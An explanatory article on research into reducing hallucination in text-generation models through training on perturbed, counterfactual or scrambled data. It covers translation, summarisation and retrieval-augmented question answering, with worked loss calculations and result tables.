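# Training on perturbed and replaced data to reduce hallucination in generation models

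## What hallucination is and how altered training data could reduce it

A generation model is a neural network that takes an input and produces text from it, such as a translation of a sentence, a summary of an article or an answer to a question about a document. The model hallucinates when it produces content that the input contradicts or does not support. Hallucinated text tends to be fluent, so readers easily miss it. The error could be dangerous in a summary of a patient's records or a translation of the instructions for a medicine. In one family of remedies, researchers deliberately corrupt or rewrite some of the training examples, hoping that the model will learn to rely more on its input.

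### Hallucination, faithfulness and truth

The source, or context, is the input an output should be based on, and the target is the text the model learns to produce for that source. An output is faithful when it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and divides hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved but the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source can neither confirm nor refute. In the survey's example, a summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, but the article contains nothing about China.

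In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used this division to count errors. For each of 500 BBC articles, annotators checked one-sentence summaries from four systems and the summary a journalist had written. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also false. The problem persists in newer models. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 of them questions with passages that lacked the information needed to answer, and most tended to answer anyway. Qwen3.6-27B answered about 57% of the time with its reasoning mode on.

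A generated statement can be true but unfaithful to its source, or faithful but false. One of the articles in the summarisation study covered a London mayoral election without giving the year. A system correctly wrote "2016", as did the journalist, but the year is still an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the article supports it. Maynez and colleagues were inclined to tolerate such additions if they are true, and noted that the field had no consensus on this. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a fictional source. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage, so it is a hallucination by the source-based definition.

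Measured hallucination rates depend on how hallucination is defined. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) defined faithfulness and factual correctness for answers that an evaluator compares with a short reference answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness. On 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness, most of the AI judges agreed better with the human labels when their instructions described factual correctness rather than faithfulness. So a method that reduces hallucination under one criterion may reduce it less under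 the other.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Ji and colleagues trace the word to computer vision around 2000, where "hallucinating" a face meant filling in missing detail and was a good thing. In machine translation, Lee and colleagues used it in 2018 for translations that lose all connection with the source after a small change to the input. Later writers used it for any fluent factual error, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) now separates "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination". Research on altered training data mostly concerns faithfulness hallucination, because one of its techniques deliberately trains models to repeat false statements.

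Translation research also distinguishes hallucinations under perturbation, which appear only after someone changes the input slightly, from natural hallucinations, which occur on unmodified inputs. The usual test for the first kind uses BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a reference translation. The model hallucinates if its translation scores reasonably well before the change (20 or more, say) and almost nothing after it (3 or less). *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) ties hallucinations under perturbation to the memorisation of unusual training sentences and natural ones to patterns of noise in the training corpus, so a method that reduces one kind may not reduce the other.

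### How a model can do well without reading its source

Write x for the source and y for the target, a sequence of words y₁, y₂ and so on. The model assigns a probability to the whole target by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the source and on the words before it:

p(y | x) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the targets in the training data as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x), which is large when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. During training, the model receives the correct preceding words at every position, even where it would have written something else, a practice called teacher forcing.

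Nothing in the loss specifies where a good prediction must come from. The log-probability of each word splits into two parts:

log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x) = log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) + log [ p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x) / p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ]

Only the second part requires reading the source x, and for many words it has little left to add.

A training example might pair the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" with the passage "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, after two years of construction" and the target "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889." The model can predict "Tower" from "The Eiffel" without the passage. Grammar does not determine the year, but the date appeared many times in a large model's earlier training data and is stored in its weights as parametric knowledge. If the model gives "1889" a probability of 0.9 without using the passage, its loss on that word is −ln 0.9, about 0.1. Using the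 passage perfectly could reduce the loss by at most 0.1, so this example does very little to teach the model to read the passage.

There is fairly direct evidence for the first shortcut, prediction from the words already written. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) divided the influence on each predicted word between the source and the partial translation, as shares that add up to one. The source's share shrank as the translation grew longer. When the researchers began the translation with words from an unrelated sentence, even just one, the source's share fell sharply at every position. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. In simultaneous translation, where the system starts writing before the speaker has finished, *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024)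 found that words that draw more heavily on the existing output are more likely to be hallucinations.

Studies disagree, however, about whether models ignore the source when they hallucinate. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), a hallucinating model largely ignored the source, but in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), the source's total influence was slightly higher than normal during hallucination. The results may differ because the first experiment provoked hallucinations by inserting a meaningless token at the start of the translation, while the second altered the source. A model can apparently hallucinate while using the source, if it uses it badly, and in that case pushing it to use the source more would not obviously help.

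Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured the shortcut in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*. For each correct word, they took the probability given by the full translation model and subtracted the probability given by a language model that sees only the partial translation. A small margin suggests that the source is contributing little, though this can be harmless for a word like "the". Training pairs with negative margins on more than half of their words tended to be mismatched. In one, the Chinese source describes twins with very different characters, while the English target asks how somebody's mother kept the peace between two very different men. Here the training target is itself a hallucination, and the loss rewards the model for reproducing it. Such targets can be common. In WikiBio, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with the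 opening sentence of the same article, 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the box, according to work that Ji and colleagues cite. Miao and colleagues changed the loss to widen the margin and gained 1.36 BLEU points in English-to-German translation. Altering the training data is another way to address the same weakness.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, documented the second shortcut, reliance on parametric knowledge. They tested language models throughout instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out users' requests, using passages that contradict well-known facts. Meta's Llama2-7B initially answered from the passage about 30% of the time. This rose to 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

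*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that examples with a passage to read are rare in the three instruction datasets it examines, but this scarcity doesn't fully explain the decline. Goyal and colleagues still saw it when they kept only the examples that came with a context. They nearly stopped it by removing the quarter of the examples whose targets the model could predict best with the context hidden. They attribute this to the order in which the model learns. Early on, examples that require the context have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates to the weights. Once the model handles those, most of the remaining loss comes from examples like the one about the Eiffel Tower, where relying more on memory reduces it further. If that is right, adding more documents to the training set won't be enough. The examples have to be ones the model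 can't answer correctly from memory, and there are ways to create them.

### Five alterations of one example

Ji and colleagues sort data-based remedies into three groups: building faithful datasets by hand, cleaning existing ones automatically, and "information augmentation", which means enriching the input. Their third group includes retrieved documents, extracted facts and "synthetic data generated through replacement or perturbation". That last phrase describes the whole approach fairly well. A perturbation is any deliberate change to a source or target, and a replacement is a perturbation that swaps one piece of content, usually a name, date or number, for another.

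The survey gives the idea only that phrase and two citations. The first is to Lee and colleagues' work on perturbed translation inputs. The second is to *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which replaces unsupported names in a summary with names from the source. The method sometimes picks the wrong name, which turns an extrinsic hallucination into an intrinsic one. The heading fits a little awkwardly. Ji and colleagues reason that extra information gives the model a better representation of the source, but a misspelled word or a false date adds no useful information and helps instead by making a shortcut fail.

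Five kinds of alteration recur in the research. They differ in which side of the example they change and what happens to the correct answer. The table applies each one to the Eiffel Tower example, with the question unchanged.

| Alteration | Passage | Target | What the model is meant to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, after two years of construction. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | |
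| Noise in the source, target kept | The Eifel Tower in opened 1889, after years of construction. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Small flaws in the source do not change the answer |
| Disturbed target | Unchanged, plus a marker for the altered task | The 1889 Tower opened in Eiffel. | The words already written are a poor guide, so the next word must come from the source |
| Corrupted target as a negative example | Unchanged | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. (Training makes this less likely.) | A fluent answer that departs from the source is wrong |
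| Fact replaced in both | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1923, after two years of construction. | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1923. | The source takes priority over parametric knowledge |
| Evidence removed, target changed to an abstention | The Eiffel Tower took two years to build. | The passage does not give the opening date. | Answer only when the source contains the evidence |

Adding noise to the source does the least to stop the model from predicting the target without using the source. The model can still predict the target just as well from the target's earlier words and from memory, and heavy noise could even make the source less useful. The noise is meant to make the model more stable, so that a typing error in the source does not lead it to generate an unrelated sentence.

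A disturbed target directly counters the first shortcut, because knowing English doesn't help the model predict "Eiffel" after "opened in". In *Non-fluent synthetic target-language data improve neural machine translation*, Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2024) built training pairs of this kind by swapping, reversing or blanking out target words. Their stated aim was to force the decoder (the part of the network that writes the output) to depend on the source. Training on these pairs could teach the model to write scrambled sentences, so they attached a marker to each source to make the model treat the scrambled output as if it were another language.

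Training on a negative example requires a different objective, because the ordinary loss only raises the probability of a target. It makes "1899" less likely only by making "1889" more likely. Researchers therefore add a term to the loss that lowers the probability of the corrupted sentence or ranks it below the correct one. This presumably works better when the invented mistakes resemble those the model makes on its own.

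Replacing a fact is meant to reduce the model's reliance on parametric knowledge. It produces a counterfactual example, in which the source contains a false statement and the target follows the source. Suppose the earlier model, which recalls 1889 with probability 0.9, gives 1923 a probability of 0.0001 from memory alone. With 1923 as the target, its loss on the year is about 9.2, almost ninety times what it was, and copying the year from the passage removes nearly all of that loss. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gives the same rationale for mixing counterfactual data into the training of a question-answering system. The drawback is that the model is trained to repeat false statements, which is useful only where the source should be trusted in a knowledge conflict, that is, when it contradicts what the model has stored.

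Removing the evidence is the only alteration that makes giving no answer the right response. Every passage in the other four rows contains a year, so a model could learn from them to expect one in every passage. Examples that teach the model to abstain correct this, but Zhang and colleagues found that adding more of them made models refuse questions that the passage did answer.

These alterations are artificial, and a model might learn to handle only artificial errors. Goyal and colleagues report that the gains from counterfactual examples stayed within domains similar to the altered data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models learned to detect which dataset an example came from instead of whether the passage held the evidence. The value of the approach depends largely on transfer, which is whether training on some alterations also reduces other kinds of error, including natural hallucinations.

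## Adding noise to the source while keeping the target

The simplest of these alterations adds noise to the source and leaves the target unchanged. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues at Google, 2018) described a way to make a translation system hallucinate by adding one word to a sentence, and compared several ways to prevent it. Training on perturbed sentences worked best. The paper's procedure became the usual starting point for measuring hallucination under perturbation. Later papers usually cite the work as Lee and colleagues, after co-author Katherine Lee, which is how it was mentioned earlier.

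### Searching for a token that derails a translation

The system translated German into English with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). According to *Hallucination*, a blog article that summarises the paper, the researchers searched for hallucinations in four steps:

1. They chose the tokens to insert: the 100 most common in the vocabulary, the 100 rarest, 100 drawn at random from the rest, and punctuation marks.
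2. They translated each test sentence and discarded it if the translation was poor, meaning that it scored 0.09 or less on an adjusted version of BLEU.
3. They inserted one token into the source, at the beginning, at the end, at the second-to-last position or at a random place in the middle.
4. They translated the altered sentence and counted a hallucination if the new translation had an adjusted BLEU score of 0.01 or less.

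Raunak and colleagues specify in their version of the algorithm that step 2 scores the translation against a human reference, while step 4 scores the new translation against the model's earlier one.

The adjustment to BLEU makes it usable on single sentences. Ordinary BLEU combines the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, and it falls to zero if any of those shares is zero. A decent translation of a short sentence can easily lack a run of four words in common with the reference. The researchers therefore counted only single words and pairs. Accounts of the exact weights differ, but *Hallucination* gives 1.0 for single words and 0.8 for pairs. Put into the usual formula, those weights yield

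adjusted BLEU = b · p₁ · p₂^0.8

where p₁ is the share of words that match, p₂ is the share of pairs that match, and b is a penalty for translations that are too short. Take a translation of 20 words with no length penalty. If eight words and three pairs match, it scores about 0.091, just enough to enter the test. If only two words match and they stand side by side, it scores about 0.0095 and counts as a hallucination. So the test admits fairly mediocre translations at the start, but an output has to lose nearly everything before it counts as a failure.

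The researchers provoked a hallucination in 73% of sentences when the model used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and in 48% when it used beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end. A larger vocabulary of word fragments also reduced hallucinations. A sentence was counted if any one of more than 300 candidate tokens caused a hallucination, so these rates don't measure the chance that a typing error ruins a translation.

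Some of the bad outputs were fluent English about something else, while others repeated the same phrase, stayed largely in German, or jumped to the end of the sentence. Raunak and colleagues later classed untranslated and shortened outputs as faults separate from natural hallucination, so the 73% covers a wider range of failures than the word "hallucination" now suggests. A tiny two-layer Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, hallucinated less often, about 15% of the time on average, though its translations were slightly worse overall.

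Accounts of the paper conflict on where inserting an extra token causes the most hallucinations. *Hallucination* states in one place that insertion at the beginning causes the fewest, and in another that inserting a common token at the beginning is the most reliable way to cause one. Raunak and colleagues cite the paper's comparisons as evidence that the first position is the most reliable, and they used only that position in their experiments.

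Later evidence supports this. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) tested 200 sentences with high quality scores by inserting a marker for an unknown word at different positions. The marker severely damaged a Romanian-to-English model's translations, though less so when it came later in the sentence. The common Romanian word "e", inserted in the same places, was less likely to cause a hallucination. How fragile a system is evidently depends a good deal on the model, since an Estonian-to-English model handled the unknown word much better. Its BLEU score stayed above 50, whereas the Romanian model's fell to around 30.

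### Training on the perturbed sentences

To make the model more stable, Agarwal and colleagues perturbed every sentence in the training data, paired each altered sentence with its original translation, and added these pairs to the training set. This doubled its size. For each target y the model now had to do well on two sources, the clean sentence x and the altered sentence x̃:

loss = −log p(y | x) − log p(y | x̃)

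The model can reduce both terms if it treats the extra token as irrelevant.

They compared this augmentation with methods that don't change the data. One was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network (here 10%) at each training step so that the model doesn't rely too much on any single unit. Another was a penalty on large weights, applied to the word representations, the recurrent connections or the whole network. They also changed the decoder in two ways, because they suspected that a small difference in its internal state might grow with every word until the translation was unrelated to the source. In one version, they tied the decoder's starting state to the last state of the encoder, the part that reads the source. In the other, they replaced the recurrent units with "chaos-free" ones, whose equations prevent such growth.

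The augmented model hallucinated least, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the reduction as significant. The chaos-free network hallucinated significantly more than the original. This counts against the instability explanation, because a decoder that can't behave chaotically should have hallucinated less if chaos were the main cause. But it doesn't refute the explanation, because swapping the units also changes the network in other ways. Raunak and colleagues call attempts to base a remedy on decoder instability inconclusive, which seems fair.

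The researchers then tested the augmented model with different kinds of perturbation. *Hallucination* reports that the model was less prone to hallucinate when it had trained against that token type or position. The summary gives no rates for token types and positions absent from training, so the size of the gap is unclear. Still, the model seems to have learned to discount particular kinds of inserted tokens rather than to ignore whatever doesn't belong in a sentence. A model that had learned the more general lesson should cope about equally well with a comma at the end and a rare word in the middle.

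We also can't tell from this experiment whether augmentation reduces natural hallucinations, because the test counts only failures that an inserted token provokes. Ordinary quality scores would help little, since studies that Ji and colleagues cite found that hallucinations do not affect a system's BLEU score.

Training without added noise can also make translation more stable. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) perturbed English sentences by misspelling words, capitalising them or putting a frequent token at the start, then had two language models translate them into Czech and Ukrainian. Alpaca, Meta's LLaMA model with additional training on following instructions, hallucinated less often than LLaMA itself in both languages. Combining several candidate translations reduced the rate further. Neither method trained the model to ignore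 stray tokens. Testing whether noise in the instructions reduces hallucination therefore requires a comparison with a model trained on the same instructions without the noise.

### Memorised sentences are the fragile ones

Why would a single token do so much harm? To test their explanation, that the sentences a model has memorised are the ones most likely to break, Raunak and colleagues needed a measure of memorisation. They adapted one from research on image classification, which asks how much worse a model does on an example if that example was missing from its training data. For a training sentence i,

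mem(i) = average score on i of models trained with i − average score on i of models trained without i

where the score measures how closely the translation matches the reference. If models that saw a sentence score 0.8 on it and models that did not see it score 0.2, its memorisation value is 0.6. A sentence that any competent model can translate has a value near zero.

They trained ten Transformers on German-to-English data, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs. They took the 100 sentences with the highest memorisation values and 100 random sentences from the rest. At the beginning of each sentence, they inserted 30 tokens, one at a time, drawn at random from the 100 most common. They ran the comparison three times, each time with a different method of scoring the translations used to calculate the memorisation value.

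| Score behind the memorisation value | Memorised set: sentences with a hallucination | Memorised set: total hallucinations | Random set: sentences with a hallucination | Random set: total hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 51 | 431 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 180 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact match with the reference | 8 | 30 | 4 | 5 |

With chrF, 51 of the 100 memorised sentences led to a hallucination at least once, compared with one sentence in the random set. About one in seven insertions caused a hallucination in the memorised set, and one in 3,000 did in the random set. The difference is much smaller with exact match, which gives credit only when the whole translation matches the reference. Raunak and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the score, which is a reasonable explanation because few translations of a long sentence match the reference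 word for word.

Two further checks support the link. The number of hallucinations kept rising as the minimum memorisation value for a sentence to enter the set was raised in steps from 0 to 0.9. When the sets included only sentences that at least four of the ten models had not been trained on, which makes the estimate more accurate, the random set produced no hallucinations.

They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each source token contributes to the next word of the translation. In the memorised set, attention was concentrated on fewer tokens, with an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.70 (entropy is higher when the weights are more evenly spread). The last source token also received more weight, 0.35 against 0.25. Earlier studies had found similar attention patterns in hallucinated translations. Here the pattern appeared in memorised sentences as a group, which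 is consistent with the model using a few cues to retrieve a stored translation. A new token at the front might disrupt those cues, leaving the model with no translation to retrieve and little ability to translate the sentence properly.

Part of the result follows from the definition, though. A sentence has a high memorisation value only if models that never saw it translate it badly, and strictly speaking, the model has never seen the perturbed version. So we should expect it to translate a perturbed memorised sentence worse than a perturbed ordinary one, even without a special theory of hallucination. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the failure will be so extreme. The model could have produced a clumsy translation with half the right words, but in many cases it produced one with almost none of them.

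Memorisation of whole sentences also can't fully explain why the recurrent model was so fragile. Raunak and colleagues perturbed sentences from the training data, but Agarwal and colleagues got their 73% on a test set, and the model can't have memorised those sentences unless the test set overlapped with the training data. It may have memorised shorter phrases, or the decoder may have been unstable after all. The two groups' rates aren't comparable, because they used different networks and different numbers of tokens.

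If memorisation is a large part of the problem, augmentation could help because the model trains on two versions of each rare sentence and can no longer tie the translation to one exact string. The benefit might be narrow, though, because the model could memorise the second version as well. Simply preventing memorisation could lower accuracy on rare inputs. Raunak and colleagues build on a theory that memorising rare examples improves accuracy on other inputs of the same rare type, because the model has nothing better to generalise from. Dropout and weight penalties both discourage memorisation to some extent, and in the 2018 comparison neither did as well as perturbed data.

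### Irrelevant passages as noise

Question-answering systems face noise on a larger scale. Many use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents for each question and give the language model what they find. The source is then the question plus the retrieved passages, and the search often returns useless ones. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking Meta's Llama-2-13B who plays Jason in the television series *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly from memory, but it answered incorrectly when it also received a passage about an actor named Jason Gerhardt, who played a character called Cooper.

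The model was tested on five sets of questions, four of which require several steps of reasoning. Adding the top Google result lowered accuracy on two of the five, and adding a random passage lowered it sharply on all five. The model sometimes copied an answer from the irrelevant passage and sometimes invented one.

Their remedy works like the augmentation for translation, but adds a whole passage instead of a stray token. They attached a passage to each question and trained the model to produce the correct answer. The passage was, with equal probability, the top search result, a lower-ranked result, or the top result for another question. For questions that need several steps, a larger model, a version of GPT-3, first broke the question into intermediate questions and answers, and each step received its own passage. Where a dataset had no intermediate answers to check against, they kept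 a breakdown only if five attempts all reached the same correct final answer. Just 1,000 examples were enough for single-step questions, and about 1,500 examples from 400 to 500 questions were enough for each of the two multi-step datasets.

On the three datasets that supplied training questions, the resulting model did better with Google's top result than both an untrained model with retrieval and a model trained without retrieval. With random passages, it was about as accurate as the model trained without retrieval, which is the best result to expect because random passages contain no useful information. Training only on top search results gave much less protection against random passages. The mixture also beat a filter that discarded any passage that did not support the proposed answer. The filter stopped retrieval from doing harm but also discarded useful passages.

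However, the random passages in the test came from the same procedure as those in training, so the result shows that the model learned to ignore passages that answer some other question from the same dataset. The test didn't cover other cases, such as a passage that is on topic but wrong, which is probably harder.

A more basic difficulty arises in question answering but not in translation. A German sentence with an extra comma still contains everything needed for the English translation, but a question about the Eiffel Tower paired with a passage about bread does not contain the year 1889. If the target is still "1889", the model has to supply the year from its parametric knowledge, and the source-based definition counts that answer as an extrinsic hallucination even though it is true. The training therefore improves accuracy partly by rewarding the model for going beyond its source.

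Yoran and colleagues saw a version of this danger and dropped single-step questions that the larger GPT-3 model could not answer, so as not to train their model to hallucinate. They acknowledge that the answer may still be in neither the passage nor the memory of the smaller model they were training. In that case, the model learns to produce a specific answer it has no basis for. The filter also keeps the questions that a language model can answer from memory, which is the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues did to keep a model relying on its source.

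*Zero-RAG* (2025) makes the trade-off explicit. Its training data contain each question without any document, with relevant documents and with distracting ones, always with the same answer. The loss is the sum of three terms:

loss = −E[log p(a | q)] − E[log p(a | q, r₊)] − E[log p(a | q, r₋)]

Here r₊ stands for relevant documents, r₋ for distracting ones, and E for the average over the training examples. The stated purpose is to make the model ignore irrelevant documents and rely on its internal knowledge. The model from the earlier example recalls 1889 with probability 0.9. If it ignores every document, its loss on the year is about 0.1 in all three terms, so reading could lower the loss only slightly. If it gives the right year a probability of only 0.0001 from memory, reading the relevant document removes the loss of 9.2 in the middle term, but the same loss remains in the other two.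 The model can reduce those only by storing the answer in its weights or getting better at guessing. *Zero-RAG* also prunes what the model already knows from the document collection, which may partly offset the small benefit of reading in the first case, because the remaining documents contain information the model lacks.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of noise. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on getting models to express suitable confidence in their answers, distinguishes passages that are entirely off topic from "relevant noise", which shares names or themes with the question but does not contain the answer. For the Eiffel Tower question, relevant noise could be a passage about how long construction took or when other landmarks opened. A third category is the counterfactual passage, which supports a specific wrong answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1923."

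Keeping the correct target for a counterfactual passage trains the model to overrule the passage, since it must answer "1889" when the source contains "1923". The counterfactual examples described earlier teach the opposite by pairing the same passage with the target "1923". Which answer is right depends on whether the user wants the truth or an accurate account of the document, and the passage doesn't indicate which. A training set that mixed both kinds of example without some signal to distinguish them would teach contradictory behavior.

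One way to add noise while keeping the target is to leave the right answer somewhere in the source. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trains a compressor, a model that condenses retrieved documents into a short summary for a second model to read. The researchers found that documents with factual errors affected performance more than irrelevant ones did, so they built conflicts between true and false documents into the training data. They create false documents only for questions with at least one document that supports the answer. If there are N supporting documents, each is made false with probability 1/(N + 1). On average, fewer than one document per question is altered, and some examples have no false document. The target remains a summary of the evidence for the correct answer.

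If at least one supporting document is left unaltered, the model can produce the target from its source alone, so this design suits faithfulness better than pairing a random passage with an answer from memory. The model still has to choose which document to rely on. It might follow the majority, use information learned earlier in training, or detect traces that the alteration left in the text, but only the first two would help with errors that people make.

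*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) criticises this line of work for treating different failures as one. When a passage is partly relevant, the model should extract the useful part, but when it is wholly irrelevant, declining to answer may be the right response. Yoran and colleagues train for both cases with one objective and one target. The paper makes the same criticism of a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, in which the model writes out how it gets from the noisy passages to the answer. It also faults these methods for updating whole layers or the whole network, and proposes adjusting only the neurons that matter most for handling noise.

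## Disturbing the target so that the model must read the source

Noise in the source doesn't stop the model from guessing the next word from the words it has already written. To discourage this, Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues at the University of Alicante in Spain disturbed the target instead. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021), they trained translation systems on ordinary sentence pairs plus copies with disturbed targets. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues extended the method in the paper on non-fluent data mentioned earlier, which appeared online in 2023, and named it MaTiLDA (multi-task learning data augmentation).

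### Six transformations of one sentence

Both papers illustrate the method with the German sentence "Es gibt andere Möglichkeiten, die Pyramide zu durchbrechen" and its English target, "There's other ways of breaking the pyramid." The parameter α sets the share of words that swapping, blanking and replacement affect, and is 0.5 in the table.

| Transformation | What changes | New target |
|---|---|---|
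| Swap | Random pairs of words trade places | There . other ways of breaking pyramid 's the |
| Unknown token | Blanks cover random words | There 's other (blank) of (blank) (blank) (blank) . |
| Copy of the source | The German replaces the English | Es gibt andere Möglichkeiten , die Pyramide zu durchbrechen . |
| Reverse | The words run backwards | . pyramid the breaking of ways other 's There |
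| Monotone reordering | English words follow the German order | 's There other ways the pyramid of breaking . |
| Aligned replacement | Random dictionary pairs replace matching words on both sides | There 's arming cold of breaking chess specialties . |

Aligned replacement is the only one of these methods that also changes the source, which becomes "Es gibt aufzurüsten kalt, Schach Spezialwissen zu durchbrechen." It shows the idea most clearly because a model could not guess "chess" from the preceding words "cold of breaking", but can get it right by reading "Schach", the German word for chess, in the source.

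Reversing the target works less directly. A good language model of reversed English would assign the whole sentence the same probability as a forward model, since both compute the joint probability of the same nine tokens. But reversal changes the order in which the model predicts them. "Pyramid" is normally the eighth token, so the model can use the seven before it, but in the reversed target it comes second, after only one. Voita and colleagues had found that the source has less influence as more of the translation is generated. The Alicante group hoped that reversal would teach the model to use the source for words that usually come late.

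The 2021 paper replaced words in the target with blanks. MaTiLDA puts blanks only among the preceding words that the model receives as context, and the model still has to predict the real word at every position.

### Keeping scrambled text out of the translations

The marker that the researchers attach to each source sentence is an artificial token that indicates which kind of target follows. With r transformations, and with the sign flipped so that training minimises it, MaTiLDA's loss over a batch of sentence pairs is

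loss = −Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [1/(r + 1)] Σᵢ log p(ŷⁱ | tᵢ, x̂ⁱ), with i running from 0 to r

Here x̂⁰ and ŷ⁰ are the original source and target, the pairs from 1 to r are the transformed versions, and tᵢ is the marker for version i. With three transformations, each version has a weight of one quarter, so three quarters of the training signal comes from transformed text that the system should not produce. Training therefore finishes on the original pairs alone. When the system is in use, every sentence carries the marker for ordinary translation.

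If the markers were missing and reversal were the only transformation, the German sentence would have two targets, one starting with "There" and the other with a full stop. The model's best option would be to give each opening a probability of one half, so its loss on the first word would be ln 2, about 0.69, however well it read the source. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues argue that unmarked mixing would degrade translation, but they don't report a run without markers.

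Results from a later paper suggest that copying the source may do harm without a marker. *Leveraging Sentence-oriented Augmentation and Transformer-Based Architecture for Vietnamese-Bahnaric Translation* (Nguyen, Pham and Quan, 2026) applied five of the transformations to a pre-trained model that translates Vietnamese into the language of the Bahnar minority, and its description of the method mentions no marker. Copying cut the BLEU score from 29.89 to 2.38, as one would expect if the model couldn't tell when to translate Vietnamese and when to repeat it. In the Alicante group's 2021 experiments, which used markers, copying left the English-to-Vietnamese score unchanged at 28.9. But a missing marker can't be the whole explanation, because it should have made reversal harmful too, and reversal scored 31.14 in the Vietnamese-Bahnaric experiment.

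The other gains in that experiment are hard to interpret. Swapping and blanking together reached 40.64, but the models trained on augmented data received twice as many updates as the baseline, because every model made two passes over its data and the augmented set was twice as large.

### Results on ordinary text from unfamiliar domains

In their 2021 experiments, Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues translated TED talk transcripts between English and each of German, Hebrew and Vietnamese, in both directions, with 133,000 to 188,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Combining reversal, monotone reordering and aligned replacement raised BLEU in all six tasks, by about 1.6 points on average. Two established methods that put random words into the source or target helped less, and in some tasks not at all.

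The gains were larger on software, legal and medical texts, which the systems had not seen in training. The table gives BLEU scores for English and German.

| Test text | Direction | No augmentation | Reversal only | Three transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | English to German | 3.0 | 10.2 | 13.2 |
| IT | German to English | 6.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Law | English to German | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
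| Law | German to English | 8.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Medical | English to German | 9.5 | 12.8 | 15.9 |
| Medical | German to English | 10.7 | 12.1 | 14.3 |

The models trained on scrambled targets did better on unaltered text from new domains, which is a real case of transfer. In the experiments with inserted tokens, by contrast, the test resembled the training data by design. The reversal result is especially informative because reversal adds no new words to the training data, so a wider vocabulary can't explain the rise from 3.0 to 10.2.

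These are still bad translations. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a rough guide in which scores between 10 and 19 mean that the gist is hard to get. The size of the improvement also depends on an unreliable baseline. In the later paper, the baseline scored 6.9 on the same IT test, and MaTiLDA, with swapping in place of monotone reordering, scored 15.3.

The method was designed for languages with little training data, but it also helped when there was more. In 2021, a preliminary run on about 4.5 million German and English pairs gained roughly one point when translating into English and nothing when translating into German. MaTiLDA, which draws new random changes on every pass through the data, gained about 1.5 points in both directions. On a Romanian and English corpus of about 600,000 pairs, it gained 1.0 and 1.6 points. On text from outside the training domain, the large German-to-English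 system improved from 20.8 to 29.0 for IT and from 23.3 to 29.1 for medicine.

### Does the model read the source more?

If the method works as intended, its models should rely more on the source. In 2021 the researchers checked this by using the technique of Voita and colleagues to measure the source's share of influence on the output. The baseline had the lowest source share in all six tasks, and the systems with several transformations had the highest. The samples were small, with 48 sentences for English and German and 28 for each of the other language pairs.

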